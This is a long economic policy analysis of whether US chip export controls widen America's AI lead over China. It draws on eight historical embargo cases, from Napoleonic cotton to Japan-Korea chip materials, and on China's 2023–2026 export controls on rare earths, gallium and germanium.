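The controls may not be why Chinese laboratories release models openly. Chinese policy was encouraging open innovation by 2015, and Anthropic thinks Chinese laboratories have begun to keep their best models private. The evidence on adoption is mixed. In one comparison of small models, developers had made 207 adapted versions of an Alibaba model by March 2025 and 55 of a similar Meta model. In a second comparison, of slightly larger models, Meta led by 287 to 33.

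Popular open models could help China by making its technology the standard that other countries build on. Unlike better chips, they do little to give China the most capable model, because American laboratories can download them and learn from them too. Part of the disagreement is about whether it matters more to have the most capable model or to set the standard.

### How the lead could widen and then shrink

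Both arguments could be right at different times. Chinese firms are losing foreign compute faster than Huawei can replace it, and American companies have made distillation harder. According to The Business Times, Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months and expects to take 12 months or longer if it loses all its overseas compute. By Epoch AI's measure, Moonshot's Kimi K3 was about five months behind when it was released. Without a newer model, Moonshot would be 11 months behind after half a year and 17 months behind after a full year. Other Chinese companies will release models in between, so the national lag would probably grow less. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) puts the possible lag at up to nine months.

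Later, Chinese memory production should grow and Huawei's software should improve. Companies that have rewritten their programs for Huawei's chips would have less reason to return to Nvidia, even if Washington lifted the controls. The US lead could then shrink, and Washington would have much less power to widen it again.

The November 2026 rule on rented chips offers the best test so far of whether the controls limit Chinese models. If they do, developers that relied on rented chips should fall behind those with their own hardware after the licensing deadline in February 2027. Comparing the two groups would also help separate the rule's effect from that of the distillation crackdown, which affects both. The comparison would be clearest if the groups relied on distillation to a similar extent.

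An earlier indication will be when a Chinese model matches Mythos Preview, which is projected for March 2027. If that happens well after March 2027, the lead has grown beyond the previous trend, though the date alone won't show whether chips or distillation caused the delay.

To show that chip controls create a stronger rival, there would need to be evidence that Chinese developers train frontier models on Huawei's chips, rather than only running models on them, and choose those chips even when they could buy Nvidia's. Foreign customers would also have to buy Huawei's chips. A short Chinese lag behind US models would not prove this while Chinese developers still rely on rented American chips and the outputs of American models.

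## What past embargoes and controls did to technological leadership

Governments have cut countries off from important technologies many times, and these cases offer some evidence on whether chip controls create a stronger rival. In eight cases between 1806 and 2019, the country that lost its supply usually built at least part of its own industry, but it seldom took a lasting lead from the old supplier. In two of the cases, most of the gain went to a third party.

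### French cotton during the Napoleonic Wars

In 1806 Napoleon closed the ports of continental Europe to British goods. He wanted to damage British trade, but the blockade also protected French cotton spinners from much stronger competitors. In 1790 Britain had about 18,000 spinning jennies, machines that spin several threads at once, and France had about 900. When the blockade began, French machine-spun yarn cost at least twice as much in Paris as British yarn did in London.

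Protection from British competition varied across France for reasons unrelated to cotton. Napoleon's troops could close the northern coasts, but Britain controlled the Mediterranean, and from 1808 a revolt opened Spain to British trade. Goods that used to enter France from the north now came through the south. Juhász (2018) used this variation in *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption* to test whether temporary protection can establish an industry.

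Juhász measured each region's effective distance from London along the routes that traders and smugglers used, counting a kilometre by sea as 0.15 kilometres by land. The average rose from 379 to 1,055 kilometres, with the largest increases in the north. The test fits this equation to data from 1803 and 1812:

spindles per thousand people = region effect + year effect + γ × ln(effective distance)

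The region effect absorbs lasting differences between regions, and the year effect absorbs changes that affected all of France. γ then measures how much more spinning grew where British goods became harder to get. Juhász (2015), a draft of the same paper, estimates γ at about 33, so doubling a region's distance from London added about 23 spindles per thousand people. The French Empire's total rose from 380,000 spindles to 1.4 million, while modern spinning firms near the Spanish border went bankrupt. Wool spinning and leather tanning, which depended less on British trade, show no such pattern, so general prosperity in the north probably doesn't explain the growth in spinning there.

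The advantage outlasted the blockade. In the draft's estimates, each extra spindle that protection had created by 1812 led to two or three extra spindles in 1840 and five or six in 1887. French spinning as a whole grew about threefold by 1840 and fivefold by 1887, so the protected regions roughly kept their advantage. They also had higher industrial output per person into the second half of the century, but not later.

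These estimates compare French regions with one another, so they can't show whether France caught up with Britain. France did go from a net importer of cotton goods to a net exporter, and cotton made up 7.5% of its exports by 1828. But Pseudoerasmus (2016), in *The Napoleonic blockade & the infant industry argument*, cites estimates that French spinners in the late 1850s produced about 40% as much per worker as British ones, roughly Britain's level in 1830, which left France nearly three decades behind. France had banned British textiles for most of that time, and Pseudoerasmus suspects that the long protection helped keep French mills backward.

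Britain's own export controls resemble today's chip controls more closely than the blockade does. Until 1843, Britain banned the export of spinning machines and the emigration of skilled workers. French firms obtained blueprints anyway and recruited British engineers, but they lacked the knowledge that workers gain only by running the machines. In the American Economic Association's *Testing the infant-industry argument* (2018), Juhász cautions that companies can now move technology and people abroad much more easily, so a country may not need protection to learn. Chip controls are meant to prevent such movement, which makes China's position more like that of Napoleonic France.

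### German dyes and the seized patents

German firms made 83 to 88% of the world's synthetic dyes in 1913, according to *The Dye Famine and its Aftermath* (Genesove, 2006). American firms made about 2%, mostly by finishing chemicals imported from Germany. When the First World War began, the British navy blockaded Germany, and the United States lost its main supplier even though the country was neutral until 1917. The largest American producer had to cut its range from 106 dyes to 15. By the end of 1915, dyes and related chemicals cost more than seven times as much as before the war, after adjusting for inflation.

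These prices attracted new producers, and 81 American firms were making dyes by 1917. Published patents helped them less than they had hoped, because the patents left out catalysts, temperatures and pressures. Du Pont, an explosives maker, agreed to pay the British firm Levinstein £25,000 a year for its knowledge, some of which came from a German plant that Britain had confiscated. After the war Du Pont hired about ten German chemists, at least one for far more than Bayer's best-paid chemist had earned.

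Genesove studied which German dyes American firms replaced. The firms were making only about a quarter of the 508 dyes that the United States had imported in 1914. Each additional year since a dye's discovery made an American firm about 1.5 percentage points more likely to be making it. Prewar imports had not favoured older dyes, so demand does not seem to explain this. Assuming that profits were proportional to prewar imports, Genesove infers that the cost of developing a dye fell by 19 to 25% for every year that knowledge of it had been spreading. At that rate, copying a dye would cost roughly a tenth as much as copying one discovered ten years later.

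The United States also confiscated German patents and, from 1919, licensed them to American firms. In *Compulsory Licensing*, Moser and Voena (2012) compared 336 narrow fields of chemistry in which firms licensed at least one patent with about 6,900 in which they licensed none. American inventors then patented about 20% more in the licensed fields. The wartime shortage and later tariffs affected both groups, so this figure measures the effect of the licences, not the embargo as a whole. Firms chose which patents to license, which could bias the result, but they often chose fields where American invention was weak. Moser and Voena's checks suggest the true effect was, if anything, larger.

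The full effect took eight or nine years to appear. In a court test in 1923, a chemist with degrees from Yale and Columbia failed to make a gout drug from its confiscated patent. A licence raised Du Pont's patenting about four times as much when Du Pont held it as when another firm did, which suggests that companies learned mainly by making the products themselves.

Baten, Bianchi and Moser (2015), in *Does Compulsory Licensing Discourage Invention?*, found that after German inventors lost control of their American patents, Germans applied for 28% more German patents in the fields affected by licensing. The increase was 17% for more valuable patents, those whose owners paid to renew them for at least five years. Some of the other patents may have been strategic filings of little value, but competition seems to have made the German firms work harder.

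American dye makers still needed German innovations in the 1920s, according to *I. G. Farben in America*, and German firms returned through joint ventures and subsidiaries. The United States led the world market only after the Second World War had damaged German factories. *U.S. Synthetic Organic Dye Industry* (Baker and Cappuccilli, 1981) puts the American share of world dye trade at about 65% in 1947 and 4% in 1980, by which time West Germany and Switzerland were the most competitive producers. In 1979, West German firms spent five times as much on dye research as American firms. The large American chemical companies had put their money into plastics and synthetic fibres, so the embargo may have helped American chemistry in general more than it helped the dye industry.

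### Soviet copies of IBM computers

From about 1950 to 1994, the United States and its allies restricted exports to communist countries through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a 1979 study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, describes CoCom as an informal body that coordinated its members' national controls. Computers became one of CoCom's main concerns.

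Soviet engineers could design good computers. Their BESM-6, from the 1960s, performed about a million operations a second. But Soviet factories made several incompatible kinds of machine, with little software and unreliable disk drives. In 1967 the Soviet Union announced a project called Ryad to build a single family of compatible computers, and its East European allies later joined. The CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* describes machines patterned on and compatible with IBM's System/360 and System/370. This compatibility let the Soviet bloc use the huge amount of software already written for IBM machines.

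Copying IBM's designs also tied the Soviet timetable to IBM's. IBM announced System/360 in 1964, and the first Ryad machines appeared in the early 1970s, after IBM had moved on to System/370. The Soviet bloc's counterpart to System/370 came in the late 1970s. When the US government blocked the sale of a $13 million computer to the Soviet Union, Time reported that Western experts thought Soviet computing was three to ten years behind and not catching up.

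Like the Soviet Union, Fujitsu and Hitachi in Japan built IBM-compatible computers, and by the 1980s their best machines competed with IBM's own. The Japanese companies could buy Western parts and licences, and they had to compete with each other and with IBM for customers. Soviet factories had production targets and no competitors. Western export controls and the planned economy both held Soviet computing back, and no one has separated the two effects convincingly. *Minding the Gap* (Cappiello, 2010) argues that Soviet policy changed in response to the controls, and that the policy and the controls together widened the gap with the West far more than either side expected.

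The controls had this result even though they leaked. CoCom had no binding treaty, and only the United States, of its 17 members, controlled re-exports, according to ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls*. Smugglers brought in mainframes and even supercomputers. Lotysz's *Circumventing restrictions* describes an American company that authorities took to court only after the counts against it had reached 55. Its president was fined $10,000. According to *Computers and the Cold War*, the United States also let Britain sell slower computers to the East so that Britain would keep helping to restrict sales of faster ones. Individual machines helped their users, but Soviet factories did not learn from them how to make the next generation in quantity.

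### American satellite rules and the European alternative

In the 1990s American satellite makers often used cheap Chinese rockets. After two launches failed, Loral and Hughes helped investigate, and Congress feared that their advice would improve Chinese missiles. From March 1999 Congress required the State Department to license communications satellites as munitions. The rules covered American parts inside foreign satellites and even technical discussions with customers in allied countries.

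The French company Alcatel Space, later part of Thales Alenia Space, responded by designing a satellite that it said contained no parts subject to the munitions rules. Buyers could launch it from China without American permission. In 2007 a Chinese rocket launched one of these satellites, Chinasat 6B, for a Chinese operator.

By one widely cited estimate, American firms built about 83% of the world's commercial communications satellites before 1999 and about 50% in the years that followed. American export controls probably caused only part of this decline. Demand for satellites collapsed after the telecoms boom ended around 2001, and operators order so few large satellites a year that a few contracts can noticeably change a country's share. But European firms advertised that their satellites were free from American rules, which suggests that customers cared about the rules.

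China lost almost all Western customers for its rockets for several years. It developed its own satellite and sold it to countries such as Nigeria and Venezuela, but it did not become a leading satellite exporter. Thales Alenia Space, a capable European company, offered an alternative that was supposedly free of American export restrictions, but found it hard to keep controlled American parts out of such a complex product. In 2013 the US government penalised an American supplier, Aeroflex, for exporting electronic parts without the right licences, and Thales stopped offering the satellite.

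### Rubber, memory, supercomputers and chip materials

Japan's conquests in South-East Asia in early 1942 cut the United States off from about 90% of its natural rubber. The government paid for around 50 factories to make synthetic rubber, and rival companies pooled their patents. American output of synthetic rubber rose from about 8,000 tons in 1941 to over 800,000 in 1945. The country relied on stockpiles and rationing while production grew. It already had large oil and chemical industries, and Standard Oil had learned about synthetic rubber through a prewar partnership with the German company IG Farben. The United States remained a leading producer of synthetic rubber after natural rubber supplies returned.

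The US-Japan chip agreement of 1986 set minimum prices for Japanese exports of DRAM, the standard working memory of computers. Japanese firms had by then driven most American companies out of the DRAM market. Higher prices helped the Japanese producers at first, but they also helped Samsung, a Korean company that had entered the market in 1983 with a design licensed from the American firm Micron. The minimum prices did not apply to Samsung, which became the largest DRAM maker in 1992. The agreement was at most one cause of its rise, because Samsung also invested heavily during downturns, when Japanese firms held back, and a strong yen made Japanese chips more expensive.

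In 2015 the United States stopped Intel from supplying processors for an upgrade of Tianhe-2, a Chinese supercomputer that was then the world's fastest. A year later China presented Sunway TaihuLight, which used about 41,000 Chinese-designed processors and was nearly three times as fast on the standard ranking test. Engineers had been developing the Sunway processors for about a decade, so the ban can't have prompted their development, though it gave China more reason to use them. On another test, which depends heavily on memory, Sunway was slower than Tianhe-2. An American machine took first place in 2018.

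In July 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, Japan tightened licensing for three materials that South Korean chipmakers needed. Korean firms quickly increased their own production of one, high-purity hydrogen fluoride, which is used to clean and etch chips. Imports of it from Japan fell from about $67 million in 2018 to about $9 million in 2020. The most advanced photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings used in printing circuits, were harder to replace. Korean buyers obtained some from a Japanese company's joint venture in Belgium but continued to depend on Japanese producers. Korea's memory-chip makers kept their world lead throughout the restrictions, which Japan lifted in 2023.

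### What went with catching up

The table compares the eight cases. The sizes and difficulties are rough judgements, and "afterwards" covers the product that the disruption affected.

| Case | Home market | Existing skills | Complexity of the good | Duration | Other suppliers | Who led afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France and British yarn | Large | Moderate | Low | About 7 years, then bans until 1860 | Mainly smugglers | Britain |
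| United States and German dyes | Large | Related chemistry, few dye experts | High | About 6 years, then tariffs | Switzerland, on a small scale | Germany, then the United States for a time after 1945 |
| Soviet bloc and Western computers | Large but closed | Strong design, weak production | Very high and changing fast | Over 40 years | Few, mostly selling slower machines | United States |
| China and American satellites | Medium, growing | Strong in rockets, weaker in satellites | High | Since 1999 | Europe | United States, with Europe closer behind |
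| United States and natural rubber | Very large | Strong | Moderate | About 3 years | Very few | United States, in synthetic rubber |
| Buyers of cheap Japanese memory | Very large | Strong in Japan, growing in Korea | High | 5 years, then a weaker agreement | Korea | Korea, from the 1990s |
| China and Intel supercomputer chips | Small, state-funded | Strong design | High | Since 2015 | Few | China until 2018, then the United States |
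| South Korea and Japanese chip materials | Very large | Strong | Moderate to high | Under 4 years | Some, including Belgium | Korea in memory, Japan in photoresists |

Every successful case drew on related skills. Du Pont knew how to run chemical plants before it made dyes, and Korean chipmakers already knew how pure their hydrogen fluoride had to be. France had many cotton workers and recruited British engineers to teach them. Technical documents alone helped much less, as American firms found when they tried to work from German patents.

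Countries that lost access to a technology also coped better if it was old or changed slowly. American firms made substitutes for older dyes more often than for new ones, and a French mill could earn money for years with machines that were no longer the best. Soviet computer makers, however, had to imitate machines that IBM was about to replace. AI chips are closer to the Soviet case because they change quickly. Huawei could eventually match today's Nvidia chip and still be several years behind.

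A large home market gave new producers enough sales to learn from, but the Soviet bloc did badly despite having hundreds of millions of people. In France and the United States, many firms competed, and unsuccessful ones could fail. China also has a large market for AI chips, and Huawei has several domestic rivals. It therefore shares the conditions that helped French and American industries grow, but also those that kept Soviet industry behind.

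The effect of duration is less clear. An embargo has to last long enough for firms to learn, and American chemists needed eight or nine years to get the full benefit of German patents. If it ends too soon, the old supplier can return with better or cheaper goods, as happened to some rare-earth mines outside China that failed after the 2010 dispute. Tariffs protected the French and American industries from such competition. But protection also let French mills stay inefficient, and the longest embargo coincided with the most lasting technological lag.

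Alternative suppliers reduce both the immediate damage from an embargo and the pressure to develop a domestic replacement. Korea had less need to make its own advanced photoresists when it could get them from Belgium. China's experience with Nvidia chips may be similar. As long as Chinese developers can rent or smuggle the chips, export controls set back their models less, but Huawei gets fewer orders from its most demanding customers.

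A country can build a large industry without leading it. Of the countries that lost a supply, only the United States gained a lasting lead in the replacement, and that replacement, synthetic rubber, was a different product from the natural rubber it had lost. China led in supercomputers for two years, as measured by one test. France and the Soviet Union built large industries that remained far behind the leader.

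### When a third country gained most

Europe gained in satellites and Korea in memory because each could already make a close substitute and was free to sell it. Customers still wanted the product, but satellite buyers wanted to avoid American licences and memory buyers wanted to avoid high Japanese prices. In both cases the rule also restrained the leading producers, so a competitor could win customers without having the best technology.

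Britain imposed the blockade to hurt Germany. The United States, a neutral third country at the start of the dye famine, had a large chemical industry and took over part of the market. In 1920 American firms also sent Japan 1.75 million pounds of dyes, about 11 times as much as Germany did, according to *Millions from German Dyes*, a 1921 newspaper report. Japan had also started its own dye industry, which had 100 firms by 1918.

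Switzerland was the only other net exporter of dyes before the war, but it could not simply replace Germany. Baker and Cappuccilli note that most dye-making countries imported their starting chemicals, mainly from Germany. A third country gains less from a disruption if it depends on the same supplier as everyone else.

Third countries gained little from CoCom, because the main alternative suppliers belonged to it. Members such as Britain sold slower computers to the East, but no country outside CoCom could offer a full range of modern machines. Some smaller members of the Soviet bloc did gain a protected market. Bulgaria, for example, became a major supplier of disk drives to its allies, but lost most of that business when the bloc opened to Western competition.

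The case of advanced AI chips is closer to CoCom than to the satellite case. The other main suppliers are American allies or partners, and American rules also cover many of their exports, so no independent country can now offer China a close substitute for Nvidia's chips. A third country has more to gain by hosting data centres, as Malaysia did before the 2026 rule on rented chips, or by selling less advanced tools and parts that the controls do not cover.

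### What eight cases cannot show

Eight cases are too few to separate the conditions. Countries with large markets also tend to have skilled workers and governments that can pay for factories. Wars that interrupted trade also changed demand and destroyed competitors. Only the cotton and dye studies compare more affected regions or fields with less affected ones, and each does so within a single country, so they are good evidence about how industries learn but weaker evidence about which country leads.

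Successes are also over-represented in the historical record. Suppose 100 countries lose an important supply and 20 of them replace it. If historians write about all 20 successes but only ten of the 80 failures, two thirds of the recorded cases are successes, even though only one in five countries succeeded. The dye famine has at least one nearly forgotten failure, Sweden's dye industry. According to the 1921 newspaper report, it had made good progress during the war but was already practically unable to compete.

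Most of the successful countries had to replace one main good. To make a competitive AI chip without foreign help, China needs advanced lithography, high-bandwidth memory, packaging, design software and many specialised materials. If each of five inputs had an independent 70% chance of being replaced within ten years, the chance of replacing all five would be only 17%. The 70% is an illustration, not a forecast, and the chances are not really independent, since the same engineers and government money can help with several inputs. A chip can also work with an inferior part. But one weak input can limit the whole product, as memory limited Sunway and now limits Huawei. The nearest precedent is the Soviet computer industry, which had to reproduce circuits, disk drives and software at the same time, but its planned economy makes it a poor guide to modern China.

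The historical cases were also slow. French cotton mills had decades to improve, and American dye firms could spend most of the 1920s learning from German patents. But Gan's scenario for an AI takeoff lasts 18 months. Even a country with the means to replace its missing chips could succeed too late to affect which country leads in AI.

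## Chinese controls on rare earths, gallium and germanium

China refines about nine tenths of the world's rare earths and makes almost all of its gallium. It has required licences to export gallium and germanium since August 2023, and to export some rare earths since April 2025. American chip controls limit the hardware that Chinese AI developers can buy, while the Chinese controls restrict materials that other countries need to make chips and data-centre equipment. Some of these materials became very scarce outside China in 2025 and 2026. Firms that coat jet engine parts had to pause production, but there is no good evidence that the shortages reduced the output of AI chips.

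### What the materials do in AI hardware

The logic die in an AI chip is almost entirely silicon. Rare earths (a family of 17 metals), gallium and germanium matter mainly in the machines that make the chip and in the equipment around it:

- Neodymium, a rare earth, goes into strong permanent magnets. They position the wafer inside a lithography machine, move the heads in hard drives and turn fans and vacuum pumps. Magnets that have to work at high temperatures also need a little dysprosium or terbium.
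- Cerium oxide polishes wafers and glass.
- Yttrium oxide lines the chambers of etching machines, where the plasma that cuts the circuits would quickly wear away most other materials.
- Gallium nitride makes power converters that waste less electricity than silicon ones. Gallium arsenide makes some of the lasers that send data between servers.
- Germanium goes into the glass core of optical fibre, and a gas made from it goes into some fast chips.

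American firms used only about 19 tonnes of gallium in 2025, according to the US Geological Survey (USGS) yearly summary *Gallium* (Schnebele, 2026). That would be about three grams for each of the 5.9 million AI chips that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2026, and AI servers use only part of the total.

China refines a larger share of the world's rare earths than it mines. Johnston (2026), in *Rare Earths*, estimates that China mined 69% of the world's rare earths in 2025 and the United States 13%. The metals are chemically similar, which makes them hard to separate, and China does 91% of the refining, according to the Center on Global Energy Policy's *Chinese Customs Data Reveal Deeper US Dependence on Chinese Rare Earths*.

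| Material | Use in AI hardware | China's position | American use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium | Power converters, lasers | 99% of primary production | 19 tonnes in 2025 |
| Germanium | Optical fibre, some fast chips | Largest producer, share uncertain | About 24 tonnes imported in 2025 |
| Yttrium | Linings of etching machines | Most of the world's supply | About 300 tonnes in 2025 |
| Scandium | Mainly radio parts for phones | Largest producer | 4 tonnes imported in 2025 |
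| Neodymium magnets | Chipmaking machines, drives, fans | 94% of the main type | About 500 tonnes a month from China in 2026 |

### Five measures and what remains in force

Each Chinese measure followed an American or allied one, in most cases within days.

| Start | Chinese measure | What came before it | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Licences for gallium and germanium | US chip controls and new Dutch limits on lithography exports | In force |
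| December 2024 | Ban on selling gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States | US controls on HBM, one day earlier | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| December 2024 | Ban on selling any dual-use item to US military users | The same US controls | In force |
| April 2025 | Licences for seven rare earths and for magnets containing them | New US tariffs, two days earlier | In force |
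| October 2025 | Licences for five more rare earths and for some foreign-made goods | US rule on affiliates of listed companies, ten days earlier | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

The October 2025 expansion was potentially the most important for AI. It resembled the American foreign direct product rules. A foreign company would have needed a Chinese licence to export certain goods if controlled Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of their value. China also announced that it would review sales for use in advanced logic chips, memory and chipmaking equipment case by case. Baskaran (2025) warned in *China’s New Rare Earth and Magnet Restrictions Threaten U.S. Defense Supply Chains* that the rules endangered semiconductor supply chains as well as military ones.

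Presidents Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, at the end of that month, and China then paused the October measures for a year, before the rule on foreign-made goods was due to start. On November 9, 2026, it extended the pause by two months, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The ban on gallium and germanium follows a separate timetable. Only the second clause of the 2024 announcement is suspended, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) lists the first clause, which covers American military users, as still in place.

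China never suspended the April 2025 licensing requirements either. In *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*, the law firm Squire Patton Boggs expected China to issue general licences, which cover many shipments at once, and thought this would effectively remove some controls dating from 2023. Johnston found that China had begun issuing them by the end of 2025, but only to selected exporters. In May 2026 the White House announced that China would address American concerns about shortages of yttrium, scandium, neodymium and indium. Henry Sanderson of the Royal United Services Institute told S&P Global (2026) that the wording suggested China would keep its licensing system.

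### How far exports to the United States fell

Licences let China supply one country and hold back another. The table compares exports to the United States before and after the April 2025 controls. The yttrium figures are from Reuters' *Yttrium Prices Jump 69-Fold As US Aerospace, Semiconductor Firms Suffer Shortage* (2026). The research group Silverado Policy Accelerator (2026) compiled the totals for controlled materials and for magnets. The monthly averages are from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, as reported in IANS's *Chip curbs, mineral supplies test Trump’s China diplomacy ahead of Xi talks* (2026).

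| Chinese goods | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yttrium products | 333 tonnes in the eight months before the controls | 17 tonnes in the eight months after | −95% |
| Controlled rare-earth compounds and metals | 792 tonnes, May 2024 to February 2025 | 56 tonnes, May 2025 to February 2026 | −93% |
| The same group, monthly average by CSIS's count | 76.8 tonnes before the controls | 19.3 tonnes, November 2025 to September 2026 | −75% |
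| Rare-earth magnets | 4,212 tonnes, January to July 2024 | 3,521 tonnes, January to July 2026 | −16% |

The second and third rows together suggest that supplies improved somewhat after February 2026, though they remained far below the old level. Magnet exports recovered much more, except those to the United States. According to S&P Global, China's worldwide magnet exports were 1,239 tonnes in May 2025, down 73% from a year earlier, and 5,238 tonnes in March 2026. By Silverado Policy Accelerator's count, the European Union received 17% more magnets in the first seven months of 2026 than in the same months of 2024, South Korea 24% more and India 39% more.

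Total American imports of rare earths are misleading. Johnston estimates that their tonnage rose by 169% in 2025 but their value fell slightly, because the additional imports were cheap products. The rare-earth oxide that the United States and China trade most is lanthanum oxide, which oil refineries use. It costs about $1 a kilogram, and China has not placed export controls on it.

Japan has also lost supplies. China tightened controls on exports of dual-use goods to Japan in January 2026, during a separate dispute, and blacklisted 20 Japanese companies in February. Japan had been the largest buyer of Chinese yttrium in the second half of 2025, but its purchases then fell sharply, according to Silverado Policy Accelerator's *China’s Yttrium Exports Remained Depressed in Q2 2026* (2026). Japan's loss of supplies could affect AI even if China never tightens its controls on the United States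 again, because Japanese firms make many of the machines that coat and etch wafers.

### Stockpiles and third countries

When supply stops, buyers first use their stocks. American gallium users held 3.4 tonnes at the end of 2025, about nine weeks of consumption. One rare-earth trader's yttrium stock fell from 200 tonnes to five, according to the Chinese commodity data firm SunSirs.

Buyers also turn to third countries, and this worked well with gallium. China's ban lasted from December 2024 to November 2025, yet Schnebele estimates that American imports of gallium metal rose from 11 tonnes to 25 in 2025. The average price rose by about 30%. Japan and Russia, the only other primary producers, together made about nine tonnes. Apart from any direct Chinese shipments in the last weeks of the year, most of the imports must have come from recycled scrap, old stocks or gallium that other countries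 had bought from China.

*Lessons from China's Weaponisation of Critical Minerals* (Kumar, 2026) cites a USGS estimate that a complete Chinese ban on gallium and germanium exports would cost the US economy $3.4 billion, or about 0.01% of national output. Kumar concludes that the United States proved resilient because it switched to Japanese, German and Canadian suppliers of gallium and recycled much of its germanium. But China's ban applied only to the United States, so it did not show how the country would cope with a complete ban. If China stopped exporting gallium to everyone, the Japanese, German and Canadian suppliers would soon run short too.

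Germanium was harder to get because China reduced its exports to the whole world. It exported 7.5 tonnes of germanium metal in the first nine months of 2025, down from 36.7 tonnes in the same months of 2023, according to *Germanium* (Tolcin, 2026). American imports of the metal fell by two thirds in 2025. But imports of germanium dioxide, which makers of optical fibre use, rose by 55%, and the United States buys most of that from Belgium and Canada. Total American germanium imports fell by about a quarter, from 32 tonnes to 24. Makers of infrared lenses and satellite solar cells need the metal, so they probably lost more than makers of fibre for data centres.

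China can make it harder to buy controlled materials through other countries by requiring exporters to name the final user. A US official told Reuters that American chipmakers had bought scandium through suppliers in other countries, but China asks licence applicants where the material will end up.

### Prices and substitutes

The price of yttrium oxide rose from less than $8 a kilogram at the end of 2024 to $126 about a year later, according to *Yttrium price surges to record as rally approaches 1,500%*. By February 2026, Reuters put the price at about 69 times its level a year earlier. Johnston (2026) estimates in *Yttrium* that the average export price in China for 2025 was only $9, which suggests that the shortage was almost entirely outside China. Chinese toolmakers probably paid close to the normal price while their foreign rivals searched for material.

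Chipmakers can afford such increases. At 69 times $8 a kilogram, the 300 tonnes of yttrium the United States uses each year would cost about $165 million, or roughly the price of 6,000 H200 chips at what Chinese buyers were offering. High prices therefore tend to direct scarce material towards firms that need a little of it for something very valuable. They don't help if nobody has any to sell, and one supplier of yttrium oxide coatings ran out. Two North American coating firms paused production, and one of them turned away smaller and overseas customers to keep supplying larger ones.

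Substitutes exist for some uses. Indium phosphide can replace gallium arsenide in certain lasers, silicon-germanium is replacing it in some transistors, and engineers can go back to silicon power converters if they accept higher electricity bills. Light rare earths can replace heavy ones in several applications. Yttrium is harder to replace, and Johnston finds that other elements generally cannot substitute for it directly in electronics and lasers. A toolmaker that changes the lining of an etching chamber also needs time to show its customers that the new lining does not contaminate their wafers.

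### What chipmakers and toolmakers reported

ASML told investors in October 2025 that it had enough material to cope with the Chinese controls in the short term. SunSirs reported that later that year an unnamed person in the chip industry rated the yttrium shortage nine out of ten for severity. In February 2026 two industry sources told Reuters that American chipmakers had waited months for new scandium licences and had asked Washington for help, but Reuters reported that shortages of yttrium and scandium had not yet affected chip production.

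One US official believed that China was deliberately targeting the semiconductor industry. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis warned that American chipmakers had only months of scandium left. He also said that no alternative source outside China was operating, which seems too strong. Japan supplied 89% of American scandium oxide imports from 2021 to 2024, refining them from Philippine material, according to *Scandium* (Johnston, 2026). A plant in Quebec is also expanding to nine tonnes a year, about twice what the United States imported in 2025. The components Patel described go into 5G phones and base stations, so a scandium shortage could stop their production without affecting AI processors much.

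These reports are limited because companies that buy scarce materials don't want to alarm their customers or reveal their stocks to the Chinese officials who decide on their licences, and nearly everyone who spoke to Reuters did so anonymously. But Nvidia, TSMC and the memory makers would have struggled to hide a large fall in output, and their production was growing quickly in 2026.

### The years needed for new refineries

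China's dominance comes more from its industry than from its geology. It is the top producer of 39 of the 74 minerals it produces, but its share of the world's reserves is much smaller, according to USGS's *Production of Mineral Commodities and Geospatial Map of the Mineral Industries* (2026). Other countries could therefore replace most of what it sells, given enough time.

Of these materials, gallium would probably be the quickest to produce outside China. Schnebele estimates that idle plants in countries such as Germany, Hungary, Kazakhstan, South Korea and Ukraine could still make about 100 tonnes a year, five times what the United States uses, although Ukraine is at war. The plants stopped production because Chinese gallium was cheaper. The United States has produced no primary gallium since 1987. In November 2025, the US government gave a company $29.9 million for a demonstration plant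 in Louisiana that will recover gallium and scandium from industrial waste.

New supplies of heavy rare earths will take longer to develop. At least five American companies were developing refineries for them in 2025, but none produced commercial quantities continuously, according to Johnston's *Rare Earths (Heavy)* (2026). S&P Global reported in January 2026 that no notable new capacity was due before 2027. The Center on Global Energy Policy considers a mine in Brazil the most credible new source of yttrium, but the mine produces a concentrate that another company has to separate, and its owner has not decided whether to build a separation plant. According to CSIS's *Rare Earth Export Restrictions One Year Later*, the whole effort will probably take years, and *From Industrial Policy to Coercion* estimates that most projects will not reach full scale before about 2035.

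By November 2026 the Trump administration had signed more than 40 critical minerals agreements with other governments, most of them not legally binding, according to Newsroom America's *CSIS* (2026). Investors' more basic worry is that China could lift its controls and let prices collapse just as a new refinery opens.

### The 2010 dispute with Japan

In September 2010, a Chinese fishing boat collided with Japanese coast guard ships near islands that both countries claim, and Japan arrested the captain. Shipments of rare earths from China to Japan then stopped for about two months. China denied ordering an embargo. It had already cut its export quotas for all countries by about 40% that year, and the prices of several rare earths rose roughly tenfold by mid-2011.

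Japan paid for stockpiles, recycling and research into using less rare earth material. It also lent money to Lynas, an Australian company that was building a refinery in Malaysia. The United States, the European Union and Japan complained to the World Trade Organization, which ruled against China in 2014, and China ended the quotas the next year. Prices had fallen long before that. Molycorp, which had reopened the main American mine, went bankrupt in 2015, while Lynas survived with Japanese support. Japan bought about 90% of its rare earths from China before the dispute, and the Center on Global Energy Policy estimates that it still depends on China for about 70% of its supply chain.

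Users of rare earths changed faster than suppliers did. In *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains*, Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues (2025) used a language model to identify patents related to rare earths, and compared industries that depend heavily on these metals with industries that don't. After China restricted rare earth exports, innovation and exports both surged in the dependent industries outside China.

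One proposed explanation for the new patents is that rare earths are hard to replace. Firms facing a shortage can't easily switch to another material, so as each gram becomes more valuable, they have more reason to invent ways of doing more with it. Honda and the steelmaker Daido, for example, announced a motor magnet in 2016 that contained no heavy rare earths. Rising demand for electric cars and wind turbines in those years may also have caused some of the new patents. Innovation by users did not create a rival refining industry, and China still does 91% of the world's refining.

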